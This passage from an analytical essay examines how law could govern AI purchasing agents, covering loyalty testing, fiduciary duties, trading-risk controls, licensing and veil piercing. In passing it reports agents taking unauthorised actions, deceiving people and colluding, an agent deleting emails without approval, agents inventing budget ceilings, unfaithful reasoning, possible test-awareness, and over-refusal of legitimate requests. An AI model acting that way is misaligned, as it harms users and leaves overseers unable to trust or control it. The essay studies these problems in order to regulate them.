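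These results are encouraging but prove little about loyalty. Only three scenarios counted as conflict-of-interest tests. The model passed all three, though it didn't clearly disclose the commission arrangements in one of them, a request for a television. A fourth scenario was meant to test whether the model would disclose a 5% commission from a software company, but the model refused the request, so the conflict check didn't apply. The model also passed all 47 checks on asking for confirmation, but some of those responses involved no purchase to confirm.

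The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small one from 2024. It only wrote replies, had no real money to spend, and nobody tried to trick it. Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method, which others could now apply to working AI agents. A current model would probably make fewer silly refusals, but it would also be better at finding ways around its instructions, which the scenarios don't test.

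Evidence on newer systems is less reassuring, though most of it comes from outside commerce. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, or about 16%. These included attempts to deceive real people and malicious collaboration between agents. They also describe a security researcher at Meta who told an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval, but the agent deleted them without it. A 16% rate in that kind of testing doesn't predict how often a purchasing assistant will misbehave, but it does suggest that clear instructions aren't enough on their own.

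Tests should also separate loyalty from lawfulness, because an AI agent can be loyal at other people's expense. In Gervais and Nay's simulated negotiations, AI agents made up budget ceilings to get a better price. This may have served their principals well, but it was dishonest towards the other side.

Training a model to refuse more bad requests may also make it refuse more good ones. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. It refused 85% to 99% of requests that broke the rules, but complied with only 71% to 85% of those that didn't. An owner whose agent refuses about a fifth of legitimate requests will be tempted to loosen its restrictions.

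### What an AI agent's reasoning can show

In a dispute over loyalty, a court usually wants to know why the fiduciary acted. Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning that a person or another model can read before they answer or act. Suppose an AI agent writes that it is choosing a seller because the seller pays the agent's developer a commission. That would be strong evidence of disloyalty, and a monitoring program could stop the purchase before it goes through.

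Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence. Kolt cites a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A on new questions but explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. Those models are old, but Kolt still considers it an open scientific question what an AI agent knows and whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

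A judge could treat an AI agent's written reasoning much like a manager's memo. A memo that admits to taking a bribe is damning, but the respectable reasons a memo gives for a purchase might be true or might hide the real ones. A developer could also make an agent's reasoning less reliable by penalising the model whenever its reasoning looks bad, since the model may learn to write better-looking reasoning and go on making the same choices.

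This matters less for the duty of care, where a judge can look at the conduct alone. Loyalty cases often turn on comparisons that the principal never saw, so it would be more useful to have a log of every offer the AI agent found and of any payments between the sellers and its developer.

### Duties on the developer or deployer

Riedl and Desai give an example of why those payments matter. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 from one seller and $425 from another, and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user sees a purchase within budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

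Training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless isn't enough, in their view, because a third party can still profit from steering it. Lee had this hidden influence in mind when calling developers "shadow principals". The user loses only $25 and is unlikely to sue, even if the steering is discovered. But over a million such purchases, users would overpay by $25 million.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose a duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of consumer AI agents, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to disclose commissions and similar arrangements, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data they collected only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's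 approval for certain high-stakes actions. The duty would cover only the task the user delegated, much as the US pensions law of 1974 makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions.

They think imposing this duty needs legislation. Agency law is unlikely to impose it by itself, because it requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and customers don't control the company that built their shopping assistant. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, and would prohibit AI agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

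Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that courts can already impose fiduciary duties on companies that deploy AI systems. Judges have long recognised new fiduciary relationships by looking at the facts, and an AI system may invite the kind of trust that creates one. Marks would look at how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself and how users rely on it. The company would then owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system had taken on, and couldn't use standard terms of service to avoid those duties.

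Marks's approach seems most promising for a system that a company sells as a trusted adviser, and less so for a plain purchasing tool. Users would have to wait for judges to work out its limits case by case. Neither approach makes hidden steering easy to discover. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits won't be enough, and would also require companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. For the $450 purchase, a regulator that could inspect the commission agreements would probably achieve more than a right to sue.

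A contract could create similar duties without a new law or a test case. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the providers accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms mostly put the risk of relying on the product on the user. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm's clients might otherwise lose legal privilege over their communications. Providers can evidently accept such duties when customers won't buy without them. A large retailer could perhaps insist on similar terms, but the owner of a $100,000 company probably couldn't.

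Even a strong duty on the developer would directly protect only the reseller company, as the user, and not the ticket sellers. The company might have a claim if the developer had taken commissions for steering it towards tickets, and the sellers could then share in whatever it recovered. If the copies simply misjudged the ticket market, the company would have no claim for disloyalty.

### The directors' duty to watch

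Directors can delegate work to an AI agent, but they can't delegate their responsibility for it. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, explains that a board that hands over decisions must still structure and supervise how others make them. Using an AI agent isn't careless in itself, just as hiring an employee isn't, but setting up an agent and never looking at the results might be.

In Delaware the main authority is the *Caremark* decision of 1996, which the state's supreme court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* ten years later. Directors are liable if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. In either case they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they weren't doing their job. Honest incompetence isn't enough, and most of these claims fail.

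In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a claim that directors had failed in their duty of oversight survived a motion to dismiss. Their company made ice cream, and its contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee and no regular process for dealing with food safety, the most important risk for a company that makes only food. Directors could be in a similar position if their company lets AI agents do all its buying and the board has no regular way of hearing about what they buy.

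The oversight duty is easier to apply to fast-acting agents than most of company law, because it covers the system that directors set up and not each transaction. Nobody expects a board to review 600 purchases in an hour, but it could be expected to have a system that counts them. *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law* suggests that lenient standards such as "gross negligence" and "utter failure" may become indefensible once technology lets directors foresee and monitor far more. Siebecker, in *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, also thinks that directors will find it harder to justify ignoring data. These are predictions, and for now the bad-faith threshold still protects most directors.

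Directors are also disloyal to a company if they knowingly make it profit by breaking the law, even if the shareholders gain. A Delaware judge explained this in 2011, when he considered claims against the directors of Massey Energy after an explosion in one of its coal mines killed 29 people. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", he wrote. A board that told an AI agent to ignore consumer law whenever the fines were cheaper than compliance would clearly breach this rule.

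The harder case is a board that asks only for profit but has seen its AI agent break the law in one out of six test runs. If it deploys the agent without further safeguards, a shareholder could argue that the board knowingly accepted the violations. A board that avoids testing so that it won't find out about a central risk is exposed to the other kind of *Caremark* claim, for having no oversight system at all.

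### Who could sue in the reseller case

The reseller company is an LLC with one owner, who also manages it. In Delaware, an LLC's managers owe fiduciary duties unless its operating agreement limits or eliminates those duties. The agreement can't remove the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing, but that promise mainly protects the people who signed the agreement. This owner wrote the agreement alone and could have waived all fiduciary duties in a single sentence.

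Even without a waiver, the duties would be owed to the company and its owner, who won't sue over their own carelessness. The ticket sellers are outsiders, so the duties aren't owed to them. Whether they can collect from the owner personally despite limited liability is a separate question.

Creditors of an insolvent company can sometimes enforce its rights. In *Gheewalla* (2007), Delaware's supreme court held that they can sue a corporation's directors on the corporation's behalf. They can't sue for breach of a duty to themselves, so any damages go to the corporation and all its creditors share them. But in *CML v. Bax* (2011), where a lender had tried to sue the managers of an insolvent private-jet business, the same court refused to extend this to LLCs. It held that the LLC statute lets only members and people who have taken over a member's interest sue on the company's behalf. Creditors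 could protect themselves by contract, which is realistic for a bank making a large loan but not for someone selling $1,500 of tickets to a customer they have never heard of.

A bankruptcy trustee could bring the company's own claim against the owner for mismanagement, but a waiver in the operating agreement would probably defeat it.

The sellers would have a better chance if the business were a corporation, but their chance would still be poor. Suppose it had three directors who approved the $5,000 limit and never discussed a limit on total spending. The corporation owes $900,000 and has $100,000, so it is insolvent, and the sellers could sue on its behalf. Leaving out the total limit might amount to gross negligence, but a common clause in the charter would excuse the directors from damages unless the sellers could show bad faith. That would be hard, because the directors had one control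 in place and nothing had gone wrong before. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to use *Caremark* against directors who misjudged a business risk, and rejected oversight claims over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. Buying too many tickets is a business mistake, so the claim would probably fail.

The sellers' claim against the directors would be stronger if there had been a warning. If the AI agent had bought $6,000 of tickets a month earlier, and the directors had read about it and done nothing, the sellers could argue that the directors consciously ignored a problem. The month the directors had to act would then matter more than the hour in which the 600 purchases took place.

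A legislature could make these duties more useful without imposing any on the software. It could require every company that lets an AI agent commit its money to name a human manager, forbid the company to waive that manager's duties of care and oversight, and give creditors of an insolvent LLC the rights that *Gheewalla* gives creditors of a corporation. The manager of the reseller company would then have stood to lose personally from a bad decision about spending limits, and so would have had a strong reason to set a total limit before switching on the 40 copies. Some people would refuse the job or want insurance first, which would make AI agents more expensive for small businesses.

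## Licensing an AI agent before it enters a market

A manager who fears a lawsuit may set a total spending limit before switching on 40 copies of an AI agent. A licensing agency can require that limit even if the manager has no such fear, test whether it works, and keep the agent out of the market until it does.

The closest working examples come from stock markets and driverless cars, where regulators already deal with software that acts without anyone approving each step.

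### How a licence differs from a charter

A charter creates a company. American states grant one to almost anyone who files the papers and pays the fee, and it usually covers any lawful business. A licence covers one activity, such as selling insurance or running driverless taxis. The applicant normally has to show some competence first, and the licensing agency can attach conditions, such as a cap on the applicant's volume of business.

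A licence is also easier to take away than a charter. An insurer that loses its licence still exists, and can pay its staff and settle old claims. An agency can suspend part of a licence for a few weeks while the company fixes a fault. These measures do less harm than revoking a charter, so the agency can act quickly and accept that it will occasionally be wrong.

### The American market-access rule

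Investors generally trade on US stock exchanges through a broker. Some use their own software to send orders under the broker's identification code, so the broker may have to pay if the software malfunctions. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5 to control this risk.

The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires a broker's systems to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies the limits "in the aggregate" to each customer and to the broker itself, so a customer with a $1 million limit can't evade it by sending 1,000 orders of $2,000 each. The full release on GovInfo also requires the broker to run these controls itself,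 so customers can't loosen a limit that restricts their software.

The rule works even if no one knows why the software sent an order, and it puts the duty on a registered firm that has capital and a licence to lose.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how its automated order router failed on August 1, 2012. The router split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It was supposed to stop once the customer had all the shares ordered.

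Knight stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server the next week, the old function started up and kept sending orders without counting them.

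The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million. Other traders suffered too, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

Knight's $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated should have stopped this. If the shares accumulated at a steady pace, Knight would have passed the limit within the first second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block orders. It relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

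Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from and had no written procedure for such emergencies. While the router kept trading, engineers tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse because Power Peg then started on those servers too. Staff had also received 97 automated emails about a Power Peg error before trading began, but they generally didn't read them.

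This is strong evidence that human supervision is a poor main defence against fast software, even when the supervisors are professionals at their desks. It is weaker evidence for licensing itself, because Knight was already a registered broker and had been breaking the market-access rule for more than a year. Its compliance staff had concluded that it met the rule, mostly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. The staff hadn't considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

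The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule. That is less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the fine can't have added much to its reasons to be careful. An outside tester might have done more good by spending an afternoon checking whether the $2 million limit blocked an order.

### Europe's tests, throttles and kill switches

The European Union's rules are more detailed. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, covers trading software and is part of *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*. A firm that trades by algorithm must tell its regulator, which can demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must have controls on that access and is responsible for ensuring that the clients follow the rules.

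The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) turns Article 17 into specific technical requirements. The firm must test its software away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. Before launch, the firm must also set limits, including on the value and number of orders. Every year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

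Once the software is live, the firm must count each order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. This helps prevent 40 copies from all getting approval under a shared spending cap before the system has recorded any of their purchases. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds. The firm also needs a throttle, which disables the system after a set number of repeated trades until a designated employee turns it back on.

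The kill switch, or "kill functionality", lets a firm immediately cancel every order that hasn't yet gone through. It can't undo completed trades, so it would have spared Knight only the trades still to come. An AI agent that buys tickets from a website completes most purchases immediately, leaving almost nothing to cancel, so the throttle is much more useful for that kind of business.

The EU hasn't changed these rules for AI, but its markets regulator, ESMA, has begun to explain how they apply. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026), non-binding guidance published in February, accepts that some firms already use generative AI to decide what to trade, often with no human between the decision and the order. ESMA expects those firms to allow for this when they set their limits, and to have "hard blocks" that a trader can't override alone or evade by splitting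 up an order. A limit on each small order isn't enough without a check on the running total, since the software might get stuck in a loop. The owner of the reseller company made this mistake by setting only a $5,000 limit per deal.

ESMA also infers from the existing rules that trading algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff must have a general understanding of them. A strict version of that requirement would be hard for a language model to meet. Requiring only that staff understand what the system may do and what will stop it seems achievable and probably protects the market better.

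American regulators have mostly been gathering information. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its December 2025 oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A month later it invited brokers to describe how they use such agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). In July 2025 the SEC asked for comments on extending the market-access rule's record-keeping requirements, which would add no new costs, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

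### What an automatic limit would change in the reseller case

The 40 copies of the AI agent together spend $1,500 every six seconds, or $15,000 a minute. If a supervisor stops them after ten minutes, they have spent $150,000. The company has only $100,000, so it is insolvent and the sellers lose $50,000 between them. To keep the company solvent, the supervisor would have to notice the problem, understand it and stop the copies within about six and a half minutes.

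Suppose a licence required a European-style throttle, and the owner set it to stop all buying after 20 purchases until a person allowed buying to resume. The copies would reach that limit in two minutes after spending $30,000, and the company could pay every seller.

| Control | Purchases made | Sellers' loss | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Supervisor stops the copies after ten minutes | 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
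| Alert five seconds after the first ticket purchase, and a supervisor who reacts within a minute | 11 | None | $16,500 |
| Automatic stop after 20 purchases by any one copy | 600 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Automatic stop after 20 purchases by the whole company | 20 | None | $30,000 |

A throttle on each copy does not help here, because no copy makes more than 15 purchases. The alert works slightly better than the company-wide throttle, but only if the software flags tickets as unusual and somebody is awake to respond. At the rate Knight lost money, a supervisor who reacted within a minute would still have been too late to prevent about $10 million in losses.

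The throttle also depends on the supervisor's attention. If the supervisor gets used to false alarms and turns the system back on without looking, each restart allows another $30,000 of purchases. By the fourth round, the company would owe $120,000. A licence should therefore combine the throttle with a hard cap on total debt that the supervisor can't raise alone.

A sensible owner would have installed all this without a licence. Licensing matters for owners who wouldn't think of it or would rather not slow down the business. The drawback is that it interrupts some trade, since a busy week before Christmas might trip the throttle several times a day.

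### Driverless cars and California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for deploying them. In November 2026 it used that power to ban the cars of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from state freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 on November 5, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

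On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The agency cited recurring incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), and will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

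The DMV could act before anyone was injured. Waymo says the construction-zone incident involved no collisions, which would have left nobody with much to claim in an ordinary lawsuit. The agency could also restrict only the activity that worried it and leave the rest of the permit in place. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), although California has no authority there.

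Copying makes licensing easier in this case because a single order to the company covers all its cars. Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake, which may be why three of them entered the same closure. A single order would likewise cover all copies of an AI agent if one company held the licence for them.

Six days from incident to ban is quick for a government agency. But if the ticket purchases continued for six days and sellers kept giving credit, the reseller would owe about $130 million. An agency can realistically stop a fault from recurring the next week by withdrawing permission, but it can't act within the first hour, so the conditions built into the software have to cover that period.

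California's regulators also had the advantage that cars are visible. A driver filmed the encounter with the highway patrol, and the video spread on social media. Bystanders can't see an AI agent buying tickets, so a regulator would need licence holders to report incidents and keep logs. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the ban as the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state in 2026, so an agency may let a company resume before it has solved the problem.

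### Model, deployer, use or copy

A legislature that wanted to license AI agents would have to decide what the licence covers. If it licensed the model, one test could serve thousands of businesses. But the same model can draft emails for one customer and buy shares for another, and the danger depends mostly on the tools and money each customer gives it. Ticket sellers dealing with a reseller company would learn very little about it from knowing only that its model had passed.

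Licensing the deployer works better than licensing the agent because regulators can identify, locate and penalise a deployer. Brokers already hold this kind of licence. But a competent company could pass the test with one AI agent and then replace it with another, or switch the agent from buying printer paper to buying on credit.

Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to grant and deny licences to AI agents themselves, because people will supervise them less closely. But because AI agents can copy themselves and vanish, it is unclear what would hold the licence. An agency can't examine 40 copies that exist for an hour, and a copy that loses its licence can be replaced before the agency finishes processing the revocation. Supposedly identical copies can also differ, as Knight's eighth server did.

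The best arrangement is probably for the deployer to hold a licence that covers a particular use and names the model the deployer has tested. The reseller company might get permission for one AI agent to buy household electronics on credit, up to $100,000 in total across all copies of the agent. Sellers could check those conditions on a register like the one Arbel and colleagues propose. The company would need a new permission to buy on credit in another market, much as Waymo needs specific permission to drive on freeways.

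For consumer shopping, though, it may be simpler to license the payment provider. The market-access rule works because almost every order passes through a broker, so the SEC can regulate a limited number of brokers and leave them to control their customers. Payment companies could control AI agents in the same way. Sales on credit, like the ticket sellers', don't pass through such an intermediary. A legislature could require AI agents to borrow only through a licensed provider, but that would take away a form of trade many small suppliers rely on.

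### What to test, and when to test again

One possible test is to give the AI agent simulated purchases and count its mistakes. Under a common statistical rule of thumb, a system that passes *n* independent trials without a failure has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean six bad purchases an hour at the reseller's pace. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

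Software can run that many trials cheaply, but the arithmetic is too optimistic because it treats failures as independent. Copies of one model may all misread the same unusual offer in the same way. The trials also cover only situations that the testers thought of, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Testing the controls is easier and more reliable. An examiner could have all 40 copies ask to spend the last $1,500 at the same time, tell them to split up a blocked order, or press the emergency stop and count the purchases that still go through. None of these tests requires understanding the model. They wouldn't show that the AI agent is good at buying televisions, but the owner already has every reason to check that, and the public needs to know that a failure will be small.

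Testing updates is harder than testing the first version. Knight's failure began with a change to old code that nobody retested. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they change an algorithm's decision rules, use it in new markets, replace an outside provider or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

The developer, rather than the deployer, often makes the changes to an AI agent, and the deployer may not hear of them. A licence could require the deployer to use a fixed version of the model, and the developer to give notice before withdrawing that version. A new version would have to go through the simulated purchases again, whereas a change to spending limits would require only the test of the controls. Small changes to the agent's instructions could wait for an annual test, unless they gave it new tools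 or a new market. These rules would somewhat slow the adoption of better models. They would also delay security fixes unless the agency let deployers install urgent ones before testing them.

The applicant would normally pay, but the cost should be divided according to who benefits from the test. If the simulated purchases cost $50,000, they would take half the reseller company's capital. If the developer paid once and 1,000 deployers shared the cost through their fees, each would pay $50. Beyond that, each deployer would pay only for the test of its own limits, which could be largely automatic.

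### Registration with checks as the AI agent acts

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose something between a register and a licence. Each AI system would be registered as a legal object and tied to one or more identified legal persons. A digital legal instrument would be cryptographically attached to each system, and software would evaluate the agent's acts against it, taking account of the law in force at that moment.

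They argue that current technical standards can show that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a program, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Courts can answer those questions only slowly and after the event. They also argue that strict liability, which would hold deployers liable even without fault, would discourage the use of AI agents unless deployers had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

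This is an attractive way to enforce licence conditions. If a regulator halved the credit that AI agents could use, the new limit could in principle bind every registered agent the same day. The approach works well for spending caps and lists of permitted goods, but not for laws that forbid "unfair" terms or require "reasonable" care.

Registration also doesn't show that an AI agent is any good. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question and acknowledge that participants outside their framework limit it. A licensing agency could supply the missing test, but before relying on the runtime checks, it would need evidence that they hold up under attack.

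If a state doesn't require some form of prior approval, it mostly has to sue afterwards. Blycha and colleagues mention a case that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A court may take years to decide what "adequate" means. A regulator issuing licences would have to define it in advance, which is difficult for frontier models but fairly easy for an AI agent that buys electronics.

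### Cost, incumbents and foreign AI agents

Many people will use AI agents only for low-risk tasks such as ordering groceries, and they shouldn't need a licence. Under ESMA's guidance, firms with simpler trading software need less testing. A licensing law could go further and exempt any AI agent that can't spend or borrow more than, say, $5,000 in total. The threshold would have to apply to the combined total for everything one owner controls. Otherwise an owner could form 20 companies, give each an AI agent with a $5,000 limit, and run $100,000 of unlicensed business.

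Large companies may come to like licensing because it keeps out new competitors who can't afford it. They also employ many of the experts whom an agency would ask to design the tests. This is a serious objection, and Knight's record suggests that large firms aren't necessarily safe. An agency can reduce the problem by publishing the pass mark, granting the licence automatically to anyone who meets it, and letting independent laboratories do the testing. European trading firms can already use a test environment from an exchange or an outside vendor. Publishing the exact test questions would be a mistake, though, because developers could train their models to answer them.

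I expect legislators to hear most often that foreign AI agents will ignore the system. European trading rules partly address this objection. When an EU firm uses an algorithm from a foreign provider that has no EU authorisation, ESMA holds the EU firm solely responsible for compliance. A firm that gives a foreign client access to an exchange must also apply its own limits to that client's orders. The regulator can therefore deal with the local firm that let the software in, without having to find the foreign developer.

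This works as long as the foreign AI agent needs a local bank, broker or payment company. It would not stop a ticket seller in Ohio from giving credit directly to an unlicensed agent abroad. The seller could protect itself by asking for payment first, which most online shops do anyway. A legislature could also discourage local sellers from dealing with unlicensed foreign agents by barring them from insuring those agents' debts.

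## Reaching the money: limited liability, veil piercing and required capital

If nothing stops the 40 copies in time, the ticket sellers in the reseller case hold 600 contracts with a company that can't pay them in full. They recover about $167 on each $1,500 order. Anything more has to come from the owner, another company the owner controls, an insurer or the AI agent's developer.

Limited liability protects owners from their company's debts, but not from liability for their own wrongs. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) quotes the Model Business Corporation Act, which makes an exception for a shareholder's "own acts or conduct". If a company's AI agent sends a van into someone's house, the homeowner can sue the owner personally for setting up the agent carelessly. This rarely helps the ticket sellers, because negligence law mostly doesn't compensate people who have only lost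 money on a contract. They usually need a court to pierce the veil before they can reach the owner's savings.

### When courts pierce the veil

Judges made most of this law, and they state it very broadly. New York's courts pierce the veil "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity". In practice, judges look at whether the owner mixed personal and company assets, for instance by paying household bills from the company's account, and whether the owner deceived creditors about who would pay them. They also ask whether the company had enough capital for the risks of its business, whether it kept records and held required meetings, and whether the owner dominated it so completely that it did not operate independently.

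Some states make veil piercing much harder. Under a Texas statute that Thompson describes, somebody suing over a contract must show that the owner used the company to commit actual fraud, primarily for the owner's direct personal benefit. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes a dispute over a $29 million deal that the buyer never funded. The court dismissed the veil-piercing claim but let a separate fraud claim continue. Ticket sellers in Texas would fail to pierce the veil if their customer had merely made a terrible bet.

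### The taxi fleet

The nearest precedent for copying an AI agent is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York Court of Appeals case about taxi companies. John Walkovszky was severely injured by a cab that belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton allegedly held stock. Each company had two cabs, and each cab apparently carried only the $10,000 of liability insurance that the law required. Walkovszky sued all ten companies and Carlton, alleging that the fleet was a single business with shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

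The majority treated this as two separate claims. If the ten companies were one business, Walkovszky could collect from the whole fleet. To collect from Carlton, he had to show that Carlton was running the business personally, for example by moving his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him, and the complaint gave no details of that. Carrying only the minimum insurance wasn't enough, because thousands of drivers each owned a cab through a company with the same cover, and a ruling against Carlton on that ground would have exposed them to personal liability too. The majority said that if the $10,000 minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

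Judge Keating dissented. He thought Carlton had deliberately given the companies too little capital and drained their income, even though a fleet on the streets 24 hours a day was bound to hurt people. In Keating's view, the legislature had set the insurance minimum for owners who couldn't afford more, and never meant it to protect a profitable fleet.

Walkovszky then amended the complaint. In a later decision, also called *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a lower appeals court let the claim against Carlton go ahead, with one judge dissenting.

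An owner of an AI agent could copy Carlton's structure by giving each copy of the agent its own company. On the majority's reasoning, creditors might then reach the other companies but not the owner. The structure would also be easier to run than it was in 1966. To expand, Carlton needed more cars and someone to keep ten sets of books, whereas copying an AI agent costs very little and the software can do the bookkeeping.

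### What the case counts show

Thompson collected 1,583 American cases decided up to 1985 and found that courts pierced the veil in 40% of them. They never did so against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, collected 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006 and found a piercing rate of about 49%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Oh left out cases that ended before trial.

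*If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015) has the most useful count for the reseller company because it includes LLCs. In a random sample of 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014, courts pierced the veil in 35%. Adding two earlier samples gives 662 decisions since 1986 and a rate of 32%. For companies with a single individual owner, the rate was slightly higher than average, at 39%.

Scholars expected courts to pierce more often for accident victims than for suppliers, who can ask for payment in advance or a personal guarantee. Thompson found the opposite, with piercing in 42% of contract cases and 31% of tort cases. Oh counted fraud claims separately and found the expected pattern, with piercing in 53% of tort cases and 46% of contract cases. Across the 662 decisions since 1986, courts pierced more often in contract cases, but in the earliest of those samples, from 1986 to 1995, they pierced more often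 in tort cases, so the question remains unsettled. In *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (2018), Dignam and Oh found only 213 usable British cases from 1885 to 2014. British courts rarely disregard a company's separate existence, though they do so more readily for tort claims than for contract claims.

Newer work suggests that veil-piercing doctrine is less random than its critics say. In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing claims. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owner deceived creditors or siphoned off the company's assets. In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, Barnard and Oh used language models to classify judicial decisions and concluded that the conventional wisdom about piercing was largely right.

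For the ticket sellers this is bad news. The owner of the reseller company neither lied to them nor took money out.

### Why a 40% rate is not a 40% chance

These rates cover only disputes in which somebody sued, the parties didn't settle, and a judge wrote an opinion that a database included, so they don't measure an unpaid creditor's chance of reaching the owner's money. An owner who has plainly emptied the company's account will often settle, and a creditor with no evidence may never sue. Thompson warns that the reported cases may not represent all those filed or decided, let alone every time a company failed to pay.

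Boyd and Hoffman note that as few as 3% of federal trial judges' decisions come with reasoned opinions that are easy to find, so in *Disputing Limited Liability* (2010) they followed 690 federal lawsuits from the complaint to the end. Plaintiffs won on the merits in only about 10% of the veil-piercing motions studied, or 20% counting cases where the defendant didn't show up. Yet in almost 78% of the lawsuits, the plaintiff either won in one of these ways or still had a live piercing claim when the case settled. A weak claim can evidently give a plaintiff bargaining power, though its survival until settlement doesn't show how much the owner paid because of it.

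Even this group includes only people who thought a federal lawsuit was worthwhile. A ticket seller who lost $1,333 on one order would spend more than that on a lawyer's first few hours, so the sellers would have to sue together or rely on a bankruptcy trustee. Winning also helps little unless the owner is rich. If the owner has $30,000 in savings, piercing the veil adds only 3 cents per dollar owed, before legal fees.

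### What the factors mean when software runs the company

Courts developed these tests to catch owners who abuse the corporate form. Much of the evidence the tests rely on means something different when an AI agent is in charge.

Corporate formalities lose most of their value as evidence in veil-piercing cases when an AI agent runs the company. The agent could write flawless minutes for a meeting that consisted of its own copies exchanging messages. Those minutes would show only that the software keeps good records, which is no reason to protect the owner or to hold the owner liable. Some courts already give formalities less weight for LLCs because LLCs have fewer to observe.

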